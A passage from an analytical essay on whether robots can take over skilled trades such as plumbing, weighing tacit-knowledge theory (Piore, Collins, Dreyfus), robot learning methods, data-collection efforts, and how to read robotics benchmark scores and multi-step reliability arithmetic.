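Piore would object to the counting itself, because he argues that dividing a job into tasks hides the knowledge in the links between them. His evidence comes from factories, where as a doctoral student he planned to collect the blueprints and staffing tables he assumed came with new equipment. He found that installation was much more improvised. Engineers or salespeople set up the machine with the plant's maintenance workers, ran it themselves at first, and gradually handed it over to people with less schooling. These workers developed their own understanding of the machine, which they had great trouble explaining, and they often altered the machine or rearranged the work around it.

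Such changes can add up. Piore cites the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where productivity rose an average of 2 percent a year for fifteen years, or about 35 percent in all, with no additional investment. A forecaster would not have predicted this rise from a list of the workers' tasks at the start, and the list might have looked much the same at the end.

He argues, roughly, that task-based analysis separates a piece of work from its surroundings to compare it with similar work elsewhere. Tacit knowledge often depends on those surroundings, including the other tasks, the other people and the layout of the place, so the analysis removes what it would need to examine. Any index score built from a task list has the same problem.

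A plumber cutting out a length of corroded pipe decides where to cut by thinking ahead to the new joint, which needs sound metal and enough room to turn a wrench. A forecaster might mark this task as ready for a machine because the cutting itself is easy, but a machine that cut cleanly in the wrong places would only add to the work.

A forecaster has to measure a trade's work in some unit, such as hours or bricks laid, before saying whether machines do half of it. Without a unit, the forecaster has only a general impression of the trade, which is even harder to check than a count.

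Skilled work can also be divided into parts without destroying it. In *Embodied Cognition and Communication*, Marchand compares woodworkers' movements to speech and proposes that an observer can break them down into component actions, gestures and postures that unfold in time. The order of these parts matters, as it does for words in a sentence, and episodes preserve some of it. In the copier repair, the second error code led the technicians to check the dicorotrons, and from that check they learned which one to replace. A forecaster can count such dependencies and, where there are many, should hesitate to assume that a machine could take over one step alone.

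There is also some historical support for thinking in tasks. Piore recounts Marx's explanation of the pin factory, the example Adam Smith made famous. Nobody could have imagined one machine that did everything a master pin maker did, but once factories had split the work into pulling, cutting and pointing wire, people could imagine a machine for each task. Piore accepts that thinking in tasks was a major advantage when technical progress meant this kind of mechanisation. For a trade such as repair plumbing, the practical question is whether anyone can split the work in a similar way, and the pipe example suggests that this will often be difficult.

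Episodes only partly answer Piore because they cover hours or days, while the learning at Horndal went on for fifteen years. A forecaster who codes a trade only once may miss how its workers adapt to a new machine, and therefore miss some of the machine's eventual effect.

### Limits of the method

Ethnographers tend to choose crafts that they or their readers admire. *Convivial Fabrication* (2026), a study of craftspeople who combine hand tools with computers, cites the chance to examine tacit processes as one reason for studying craft. Researchers who study crafts where they expect tacit knowledge will usually find some, but their findings don't show how much roofers have. The study also relies on 23 interviews of 30 to 75 minutes, less than 29 hours in total, and interviews are a weak way to learn about skills that people cannot describe.

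Long fieldwork covers very few people. Massing complains that Marchand's book on Djenné follows only three or four masons in depth, out of about 200. Ethnographers also rarely compare trades on a common scale. Marchand and Orr looked for different things, so their accounts cannot show that masons rely on tacit knowledge more than copier technicians do. Coding both accounts with the same marks helps a little, but it cannot supply observations that neither man made.

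Machines rarely appear in these studies except as things to repair. *Can Any Hairdresser Fix a Car?* (2019) is a partial exception. A French car manufacturer asked a team of anthropologists and designers to study how garage mechanics used its computer diagnostic tool and to recommend improvements. But the team did not test how well the tool worked without a mechanic.

The most serious limit is that what a worker finds hard to explain may not be hard for a machine to learn from examples. Piore conjectures that such machines may even learn tacit knowledge more easily than formal knowledge, but this depends on somebody having recorded the examples.

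Tasks that are easy to describe can also be hard for a machine. Orr's technician needed a long, tangled explanation for the diagnosis, though it had left a trail of error codes that a program could use. He described the repair in half a sentence, "Put a new dicorotron in it", which was enough for his listeners. A robot would have had to reach into the copier, remove the dead part and fit the new one without damaging anything around it.

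## Judging which tacit knowledge a machine can acquire

Coding an episode shows what a worker sensed and did, but not whether a machine could learn to do the same. Polanyi's paradox is too coarse to settle that question. Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds is more useful because it sorts the knowledge by why nobody has put it into words. Collins claims that machines can acquire some tacit knowledge but not all of it.

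Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell but have not told. In a 2011 reply to two reviewers in the Polanyi Society's journal, Collins gave ordinary reasons for this: people keep secrets, or do not realise what somebody else needs to know. The copier technician who hid a sheet of tips from inspectors was keeping a secret. A plumber might not think to mention that the valves in a certain block of flats close anticlockwise, because everyone at the firm knows it.

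Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. People cannot put it into words because of the limits of their nerves, muscles and attention. Examples include balancing on a bicycle and feeling when a thread is about to turn.

Collective tacit knowledge is held by a social group, and people pick it up by taking part in the group's life. Plumbers know, for example, that pipes in a customer's kitchen have to look straighter than pipes behind a boiler. How straight they have to look depends on the customer, the town and the decade.

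Collins argues that people could in principle make relational knowledge explicit by asking the right questions, and somatic knowledge explicit by measuring the body. He thinks they could never do this completely for collective knowledge, and that machines lack collective knowledge because they do not share people's social life.

Most skilled actions combine different kinds of tacit knowledge. Soldering a joint takes a tip about flux, a steady hand and a sense of what looks tidy. The philosopher Charles Lowney, one of the two reviewers, thought Collins had separated a master craftsman's skill too sharply from social fluency, since craftsmen also adapt creatively to new situations. A forecaster should therefore classify each piece of knowledge a trade uses rather than the trade as a whole.

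### A laser that nobody could build from instructions

Collins's classification grew out of his early work on physicists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to build their own. Collins chose this case for *The TEA Set* (1974) partly because whether a laser worked was a clear test of whether its builders had acquired the knowledge. The equipment also cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

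Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) recounts that he found no scientist who had succeeded with written sources alone. Everyone who got a laser working had learned something crucial through personal contact. Even a scientist who had already built one had surprising difficulty building a second.

The length of one wire at the top of the TEA laser mattered. The laser needed electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, and a longer wire has more inductance, which slows the pulse. In the early days, scientists did not necessarily know this, but those who copied an existing laser gave theirs a short wire too, without knowing why.

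*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly be tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the wire. The objection seems right about the word "knowledge", but it makes the case more useful for thinking about robots. Copying passed on a detail that the original builders could not have described and had no feel for. A robot trained on recordings might pick up such details the same way, if its body and tools let it reproduce them. If its designers give it a longer wrench or a stiffer wrist, it may lose a detail that nobody knew was important.

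Once somebody had noticed the wire, a single sentence was enough to pass the knowledge on, as with the copier technicians' tips.

### A machine that makes the same loaf

The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi told a well-known story in 1995 about a home bread-making machine. A software developer at the Japanese company Matsushita trained with a hotel's head baker, noticed how he twisted the dough while stretching it, and helped engineers reproduce the movement in the machine. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the machine and its manual now contained the baker's tacit knowledge.

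In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this by making bread with and without such a machine and comparing the actions involved. They used a distinction Collins had drawn with the philosopher Martin Kusch between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, explains that mimeomorphic actions are those people want to do the same way every time, such as a golf swing. Polimorphic actions are those people vary to suit the social situation, as when a baker decides what sort of bread customers would like.

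Collins and Ribeiro found that the machine copied only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success depended on help that a master baker would not need. The owner has to measure the ingredients, for example, and somebody has to supply flour that suits the machine's fixed programme.

A machine can produce the same loaf as a baker without having the baker's knowledge. If the flour is damp, the baker will notice and adjust, but a basic machine will run its usual programme. A forecast about automation, though, is concerned with output. If machines made half of a town's bread, they would be doing half of the work, measured by output, whatever they knew.

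The study still shows where to look for the missing skill. When a machine matches a tradesperson's result, a forecaster should list the people who make that possible, such as the two masons and the labourer who worked around the bricklaying robot SAM. The forecaster should then find out what happens when the materials vary.

### Dreyfus on expertise

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, thought that a skill was much harder to separate from the person who has it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. A novice plumber follows the same rules in every situation, such as how many turns of tape to put on a thread. With experience, the plumber learns to recognise signs that no one can define out of context, and eventually sees what to do without consulting any rule.

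The Dreyfus brothers denied that experts unconsciously follow the same rules as beginners. They cited a study of Air Force flight instructors, who taught trainees to scan the instruments in a fixed order. Researchers tracked the instructors' eyes and found that the instructors did not follow that order themselves. An engineer who interviews an expert may therefore learn the rules taught to beginners.

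Dreyfus's best argument is about relevance. A plumber under a house could attend to any number of things, from the colour of the rust to the sound of the boiler. A machine working from stored facts would need a rule for deciding which ones matter, another for deciding when that rule applies, and so on without end. People avoid this, he argued, because they have bodies and something at stake. A plumber holding a torch sees dry timber as a danger without having to look up the fact that timber burns.

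Dreyfus accepted that part of this argument doesn't apply to machines that learn from examples, since nobody gives them rules. But he doubted that they would generalise as people do, because any set of examples fits many patterns. He thought a machine might need something like a human body and human needs to settle on the patterns that matter to people. For instance, a network trained on videos of plumbers might learn to stop pulling at the point when plumbers usually let go of the wrench, rather than when the pipe starts to twist.

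Collins disagreed with Dreyfus about the role of the body in skill. Skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they first learned, but Collins took this as a fact about human beings, not about typing. A machine that scans print could type as fast as any person by a different method. According to Lowney, Collins mainly criticized Dreyfus for not distinguishing physical skill from social skill.

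The evidence so far supports Collins on perception, because neural networks with no body learned to recognise chairs and other objects. The question is more open for manual work, because a robot has to act on what it perceives. Dreyfus's worry about generalising also applies to physical and social skills. Researchers can test whether a machine generalises by changing something that should not matter, such as the colour of a pipe, and something that should, such as its wall thickness.

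### From "cannot be told" to "cannot be automated"

The typing machine shows one way the inference fails. Engineers do not have to reproduce what goes on in a skilled person if another method gives the same result. Polanyi himself supplied a formula for riding a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of tilt. Nobody could ride by working this out, but Collins observed that a robot with much faster reactions might.

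Something similar may be possible for the seized fitting. Suppose an engineer adds sensors to a wrench to measure torque, or turning force, and angle. While the pipe is only twisting like a spring, torque should rise in proportion to the angle. It should drop suddenly if the thread breaks loose and level off if the pipe begins to give way, though readings from real fittings would be messier.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticises Collins for treating a person's knowledge as less tacit because a robot elsewhere can do the task. A plumber's feel for a thread is no easier to explain after somebody has built a wrench that does the same job. This is a fair criticism of Collins as a philosopher of knowledge, and it also shows why tacitness predicts automation so badly. A machine can become able to do a task without any change in what the worker knows.

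As Autor recognised, the inference also fails when a machine learns from examples. But examples help only if they contain the information the machine needs, and in the trades they may not, for at least three reasons.

The most obvious obstacle to a machine learning tacit knowledge is that nobody records some of the signals tradespeople rely on. If a plumber decides when to stop tightening by how much the wrench resists, a video shows when the plumber stopped but not the resistance. Sensors could fill this gap in the data, so it isn't a permanent limit on machines.

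Rare events are harder to deal with. Suppose each of 200 unusual faults turns up in one call out of 1,000. Together they affect about a fifth of all calls. Yet someone who records 1,000 calls will get only one example of each on average, and about 74 of the 200 will not appear at all. Few plumbers have met every fault either, but they can often reason from how pipes and valves work. How much rare faults delay automation therefore depends on how well a machine can reason this way.

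Tacit knowledge also includes the norms of the group, such as what counts as a good enough job. Collins would say that a machine cannot have this knowledge at all, but the boundary of what he calls collective knowledge has not been very stable. The physician Stephen Henry, his other reviewer, used identifying rashes as an example of it. Henry wrote in 2011 that it was probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably recognise a rash as it changed shape and moved around the body. Object recognition improved sharply a year or two later, and learned vision systems turned out to be good at handling that kind of variation.

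Some philosophers also reject the idea that groups hold knowledge. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that Collins, like some philosophers before him, confuses what is logically necessary for understanding with a factual claim about groups. If each person simply develops similar habits by dealing with others, a machine might develop some of them too by dealing with enough people or reading enough of what they wrote. Language models have probably learned that visible pipes should be straight, because people write about such things. They are less likely to have learned what a particular landlord will put up with or what the local inspector lets pass.

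The seized fitting involves all of Collins's kinds, and each requires something different:

| What the plumber knows | Kind | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that piped this street used a sealant that softens with heat | Relational | Somebody to tell it, or past repair records |
| The pipe is twisting and the thread is not turning | Somatic | Torque and angle readings from many old fittings, including some that broke |
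| This customer would accept a visible new length of pipe | Collective | Knowledge of local standards, and a way to ask the customer |

### How robots learn a manual task

In learning from demonstration, an operator usually records hundreds of demonstrations by steering a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, often by moving a second copy of the robot that the first one imitates. The roboticist Benjie Holson described this practice in a 2025 blog post, which his colleague Rodney Brooks quotes at length in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Three hundred recordings of 20 seconds come to 100 minutes. If the computer saves the camera images and the operator's commands 30 times a second, it collects 180,000 pairs of an observation and an action.

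Engineers then use these pairs to train a policy, a function that takes current sensor readings and gives the robot's next movement. In the simplest version, training adjusts the policy *π* to minimize the sum of (*π*(*o*) − *a*)², where *o* is a recorded observation and *a* is the operator's action. This can fail when there are two good ways to do something. If half of the operators reach around a pipe to the left and half to the right, their average movement hits the pipe. Many newer policies therefore learn a range of possible movements and choose one.

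A policy that imitates well can still fail, because its mistakes accumulate. A small error puts the robot in a position that no operator recorded, where the next error is likely to be larger. A robot that makes an unrecoverable mistake in one decision out of a hundred would complete a task of 100 decisions only 37 percent of the time. The usual remedy is for a person to watch the robot, take over when it goes wrong and demonstrate the recovery. Engineers then add these recordings to the data and retrain the policy.

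In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and does not depend on copying. It tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The robot may discover a better method than its teachers used. But somebody has to define success, put everything back for the next attempt and accept the damage from failures. A robot can practise folding a towel thousands of times, but if it practises on rusted pipes, it needs another pipe after each failure.

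The best results of 2025 combined these methods. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning* (Luo et al., 2025), robots practised tasks such as plugging memory into a computer's motherboard while a person stepped in to correct them. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded nearly every time, on average about twice as often as with imitation alone. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence used demonstrations, practice and corrections to train robots for longer jobs, including making espresso and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, adding practice and corrections more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failures.

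These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that machines cannot learn fine manual skills because people cannot explain them. They are less informative about repair, where the worker may never meet the same fitting twice. A robot that needs an hour of practice for each new joint would suit a factory, but it would be too slow for an urgent repair, such as restoring a customer's water.

According to Holson, operators recording demonstrations in 2025 got no good information about the forces at the robot's wrists, had little control of individual fingers and could not feel what the robot touched. He estimated from videos that the robots were accurate to between one and three centimetres. He called these general trends with exceptions. The motherboard is one, since a memory module will not go in if it is a centimetre off. Such demonstrations suit folding towels, which a robot can do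 by pinching and looking. A plumber starting a thread, however, has to align the two parts to well under a millimetre and feel whether the threads have crossed.

### Recording plumbers at work

Demonstrations of repair work have also been scarce, and in October 2026 a company that sells data to AI and robotics developers began paying for them. HUMXN (2026) announced free plumbing, electrical, heating and air-conditioning repairs, along with duct and carpet cleaning, in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. The company pays local firms for the work, and the technicians wear recording equipment on the job. It chose these cities partly for their variety of climates, buildings and equipment.

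HUMXN wants the recordings to cover a whole repair, including what the technician examines and tests, which tools they choose, how they respond when conditions change, and how they decide that the job is finished. If it succeeds, the recordings will contain much of what an ethnographer would write down, but from many more jobs. They may also capture relational knowledge, because a camera records technicians' tricks whether or not they think to mention them.

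The recordings will leave out some of the hardest work. HUMXN excludes emergency calls, roofing, new construction and large renovations, and generally accepts only jobs of up to about a day, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Firm Offers Free Home Repairs* (2026). The data will therefore not include a burst pipe at night. HUMXN also reviews each request individually, so faults that need unusually expensive parts may be missing too. Someone who used these recordings to estimate how difficult plumbing is would underestimate it, whereas relying on technicians' stories leads to an overestimate.

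The company says it blurs or removes faces, names, mail and information on screens before sharing the footage. This is sensible for privacy, but if the blurring extends to a boiler's display, it will remove the error codes the technician was reading. Obscuring faces also removes the customer's expression, which may be the technician's best evidence about whether a repair is good enough.

The largest omission is probably force. HUMXN describes its equipment only as wearable capture technology, says it focuses on hands, tools and the equipment under repair, and mentions no sensors for touch or torque. It also doesn't mention returning later to check the repair. A recording that ends with the technician's final test cannot show whether a joint leaked six months later, so a machine trained on it would learn which repairs technicians accept, even if some of those repairs later fail.

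Other companies collect similar recordings. Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data* reported that Shift, a New York startup, offered free home cleaning in May 2026 in return for video from the cleaners' head cameras. Human Archive, whose workers also do home services, uses tactile gloves and motion-capture suits as well as cameras. But Trend Hunter's *Egocentric Data Capture Devices* lists more than 1,000 headsets and just over 50 sensor devices for the company, so most of its recordings presumably contain no touch data either.

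### Whether video is enough

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn to be dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company makes warehouse robots on wheels, so he has both experience and a commercial interest in the question. He mainly criticized two companies that relied on video. Figure planned to teach its humanoids from first-person recordings of people, and Tesla had begun using footage from workers who wore five cameras on helmets and backpacks.

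These companies hope to repeat what learning from large amounts of data did for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that the data in those cases was already processed. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and speech-recognition systems start from signals processed in similar ways. People had likewise developed cameras and writing so that somebody in another place could see or read. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back, and Brooks concludes that nobody yet knows what data to give the network.

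He also cites the physiology of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In one video from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long.

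The videos show how much fingertip touch helps, but they do not show that dexterity is impossible without it. The woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. She had also spent a lifetime handling small objects with normal fingertips. A robot trained only on video would have neither that feeling nor that experience.

Figure argues that what people do in ordinary videos should transfer directly to a humanoid, because it sees from roughly the same height as a person and has similar joints. Others point to the quantity of video available. In November 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released 100,000 of its million hours of first-person recordings, with the positions of the head and hands. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, argues that collecting as much by steering robots would take decades. That depends on the number of robots.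 Fifty robots working 2,000 hours a year each would need only one year, but they would cost far more than cameras. O'Shei accepts that video doesn't record touch or the forces at the joints.

Hand tracking does not fully make up for this. According to *Egocentric Data Collection for Robot Training*, a guide by Unidata, which sells such data, tracking gets worse just as the hand closes on an object, because the object and the fingers hide one another. Video is therefore least reliable when touch starts to matter.

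A better reply to Brooks is that a robot could collect the touch data itself instead of getting it from people. It could learn from video where to put the wrench and in what order to try things, then learn how hard to pull by practising with its own force sensors. The 2025 results on learning by trial make this plausible. The robot would need many old fittings to practise on, but a company could buy those from demolition sites.

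Researchers are finding ways to record touch. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a robot hand with touch sensors sits about ten centimetres from the operator's hand and moves with it. The operator feels the resistance at the robot's joints while the sensors record what its fingers touch. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of mostly professional activities, recorded with video, body and finger movements, and touch. NVIDIA has released a thousand times as much data without touch, and the tests with humanoids have so far taken place in simulation.

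Commercial touch sensors are still crude compared with skin. Data Collection Online's *Changingtek Robotics Launches High-Precision Tactile Sensing Data Collection Hand, Uhand* (2026) describes a recording hand, launched by the Chinese company Changingtek in May 2026, that has 2.34 sensing points per square centimetre. A fingertip has roughly a hundred times as many receptors per square centimetre, or more. The device also takes only 30 readings a second, so it cannot register vibrations faster than 15 a second. People often notice that something is slipping from much faster vibrations.

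However, a repair robot may not need anything like skin to loosen a seized fitting, because much of what a plumber feels through a long wrench is torque, which ordinary sensors have measured accurately for decades. Data about seized fittings is scarce mainly because plumbers' wrenches don't record it. If torque sensing is enough, the somatic part of this task is closer to automation than Brooks's argument suggests, though starting a thread by hand or finding a leak with the fingertips may take longer to automate.

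Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same robot on the same videos, giving only one of them torque readings, and letting both practise on the same number of old fittings. Each would then try 100 fittings it had not handled before. If the robot without torque readings broke no more pipes than the other, Brooks would be wrong about this task. Until then, a forecaster can watch what the data companies collect. A large set of repair recordings that included torque would be a reason to shorten the estimated capability lag for this kind of work, even before any robot had used it.

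## Reading robotics benchmarks as evidence about a trade

A forecaster usually can't arrange for a robot to try 100 old fittings, and must rely on tests that researchers and companies have already run on other tasks. A benchmark is a test that gives different systems the same kind of task under the same rules. Robots' scores in late 2026 range from zero to 100 percent on tasks that sound about equally hard, so the rules deserve as much attention as the scores.

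The designers of a manipulation benchmark, which tests how well robots handle objects, choose the objects, the rooms, the number of attempts, the time limit and how much help a robot gets. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. The same model could therefore get very different scores on the same task, depending on whether it has such a controller.

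### Household tasks in simulation

BEHAVIOR is an annual challenge in which a simulated robot with two arms does household tasks such as cooking a hot dog. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) reports that the 2025 challenge had 50 tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average. Each system tried each task ten times from varied starting conditions. The winning team finished 12.4 percent of its attempts, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*.

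A year later the second-placed team finished 41.2 percent on a harder test. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers had doubled the number of tasks to 100, used seven simulated homes instead of three, and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. Under the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), the final ranking depended on hidden arrangements of each task, so teams could not tune their systems to those arrangements.

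The organisers also supplied 200 human demonstrations of each task, nearly 20 hours' worth. BEHAVIOR therefore mostly measures whether a robot can repeat a familiar task in a new arrangement. Repair plumbers do that most days, but they also meet jobs nobody has shown them.

The organisers rank teams by Q-score, the share of a task's goals that the robot achieved. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defends this as a smoother and more reliable way to compare systems than counting only complete successes. Q-score is less suitable for judging a trade, since a customer has little use for a joint that is only partly watertight. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports one system's results by task. The system scored 0.70 on both cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom, but it finished the pie in seven of ten attempts and the bathroom in only two. It finished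 making cabinet doors, one of the tasks closest to a trade, in one of ten attempts.

### Comparisons on real robots

Simulated water and rust behave only as realistically as somebody has programmed them to, so tests on real robots deserve more weight. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a network of evaluators who choose their own tasks and places. Each runs two policies on the same task, without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 comparisons, and the resulting ranking came closer to an exhaustive one than rankings from single-site tests did. However, *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that all the comparisons used one type of arm, and that the evaluators' freedom makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single factor.

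That freedom makes RoboArena attractive to a forecaster worried about irregular environments, but its rankings don't show how often a policy succeeds. If one policy picks up a wrench and drops it, and the other never finds the wrench, the first wins, so a policy could win every comparison without finishing a job.

XDOF, which builds equipment for robotics research, publishes success rates from its Ember-0 test. Two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, while people mark every failed grasp and collision. OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts in November 2026, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Its predecessor had succeeded in 19.6 percent two months earlier.

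### Assembly and the humanoid test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed task boards for testing robotic assembly. A robot has to insert pegs, mesh gears, thread nuts, plug in connectors, and route belts and cables. Laboratories can build identical boards and compare results. The boards are closer to plumbing than most household tasks are because the parts have to fit, but the parts are clean, undamaged and in plain view.

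Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2, a robot-control model from mid-2026, give a rough idea of how well robots now do this kind of work, although they do not come from NIST's boards. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 89.6 percent for precise insertion by a pair of arms with simple grippers. A humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but managed to screw one in in just 36 percent. The difference is plausible because a bulb already in its socket is aligned with the thread, whereas a robot putting one in has to find the alignment itself, as a plumber does when starting a new fitting.

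A humanoid test from November 2026 covers a wider range of skills. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes language models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

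Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across tasks. It succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Yet in the same month Astra unfolded T-shirts with XDOF's real arms. Whether a model can handle cloth also depends on the robot, the task and the help allowed.

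### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The highest of these scores from a workplace comes from tests in car factories. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the next version of Google DeepMind's model in November 2026. DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers, with a 96% success rate according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

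According to AgendAR's *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot had to take brackets lying at random in bins and set them out in the order that the cars on the line needed them. The robot had to cope with some variation, but only within one task, with rigid parts and in a place the factory controls. AgendAR adds that a person does this work almost without error, and that a failure rate of 4 percent matters on a car line.

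DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept. It did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. A success rate for "the task" could refer to handling one bracket or filling a whole container. If each container holds 20 brackets, a robot that fills 96 percent of containers correctly handles about 99.8 percent of brackets correctly, while one that handles 96 percent of brackets correctly makes a mistake in more than half of the containers.

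### From one step to a whole job

The same arithmetic applies to any job with several steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At 96 percent a step, a 20-step job succeeds 0.96^20 = 44 percent of the time. To finish 95 percent of such jobs, a robot needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7 percent, at each step.

A robot that can retry a failed step does much better. If it detects every failure and gets one more attempt with the same 96 percent chance of success, both attempts fail only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 percent of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.84 percent of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 97 percent of the time.

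| Success at each attempt | 20-step jobs finished with no retries | 20-step jobs finished with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 96% | 44% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

Allowing one retry at each step helps more here than cutting the failure rate from 4 percent to 1 percent. Robots do better at folding laundry than their accuracy would suggest, partly because they can drop a sleeve, try again, and lose only a few seconds.

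But the calculation depends on the robot noticing its failures. If it notices only half of them, each step succeeds 97.9 percent of the time and the whole job succeeds about 66 percent of the time. The robot could miss a fitting that leaks a drop an hour, for example, because it looks the same as a good one when the robot leaves.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Suppose a robot can do every step in 96 houses out of 100, and none in the other four because it cannot grip their type of pipe. Its average success rate per step is 96 percent, and it finishes 96 percent of jobs rather than the 44 percent the formula predicts, but retrying adds nothing. When failures cluster in this way, first attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts and retries succeed less often.

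A robot can also complete one step in a way that prevents the next. In work by Rui and others on BEHAVIOR tasks, cited by He and colleagues, completing one skill did not necessarily leave things ready for the next. For example, a robot may pass a test of "remove the valve" but leave the pipe at an angle where the new valve won't fit.

### Cuts, floods and live wires

Some failures do not allow a second attempt. A plumber who cuts a pipe too short may have to replace the whole length. Tightening a burst joint does not repair the water damage to the ceiling below, and touching a live wire can kill somebody. If a robot succeeds on 96 percent of attempts at each step of a 20-step job, and every step allows one retry, it finishes about 97 percent of jobs. If three of those steps do not allow a retry, it finishes about 86 percent. To reach 95 percent, it would have to succeed about 99.2 percent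 of the time on each of those three steps.

Tradespeople already take precautions to reduce the number of irreversible steps. They shut off the water, switch off the circuit and test that it is dead, or put the parts together dry before gluing them. A robot could follow the same routines. The forecaster therefore has to count only the steps that remain irreversible after sensible precautions, usually fewer than there first appear to be.

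Benchmarks are too small to establish the reliability these steps need. A system with a true success rate of 80 percent would still succeed ten times out of ten, as Astra did on the abacus, about one time in nine. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.7 percent of the time would require about 1,000 attempts without a failure. Thirty attempts per task, as in Ember-0, are enough to compare language models but far too few to establish that level of reliability.

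### Six questions about a score

Before carrying a score over to a trade, a forecaster can ask:

- New places: did the robot work in buildings it had never been in, or in rearranged versions of familiar rooms?
- Contact forces: did it have to push, twist or hold back by the right amount, and would too much force have broken anything?
- Limp or hidden materials: did anything bend, flow or disappear behind something else?
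- Speed: how long did the work take on a real clock, including the time the computer spent on decisions?
- Hours without help: how long did the robot go on before a person had to reset it, rescue it or put the objects back?
- Damage done: what did the failures break, and did the score take account of it?

Simulated tests can be misleading about speed. He and colleagues report that a system built on GPT-6 Astra finished 37 percent of the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks within the official step limit. But preparing for and carrying out a task took more than 400 minutes of real time on average, compared with about six for the human demonstrations. For real robots, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, and that each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing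 charges. Since nine attempts in ten fail, each attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs roughly $11.50, so the time per finished task is long mainly because of the failures.

The number of hours a robot works without help is harder to find. Most tests reset the scene before every attempt, so a robot that knocks a part under a cupboard doesn't have to continue without it. The published accounts of the Mercedes-Benz trial give no running time.

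Most scores also count every failure equally, whether the robot dropped a cup or flooded a kitchen. A robot that floods one house in 500, at $20,000 a flood, causes an average of $40 of damage per job, which a success rate of 99.8 percent would not reveal. However, He and colleagues mention tests by Rasouli and others that measure how safely a robot handles objects and how it affects the things around them. Artificial Analysis also limits spills, but its limits are loose by a plumber's standards. A model can pass after spilling 5 percent of the water when making coffee or 20 percent when watering plants.

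### A leaking valve under a sink

Take a common plumbing task, replacing the leaking shut-off valve under a kitchen sink. The valve screws onto a pipe that comes out of the wall, and a flexible hose runs from it to the tap. The closest scores from these tests are only loosely related to the work:

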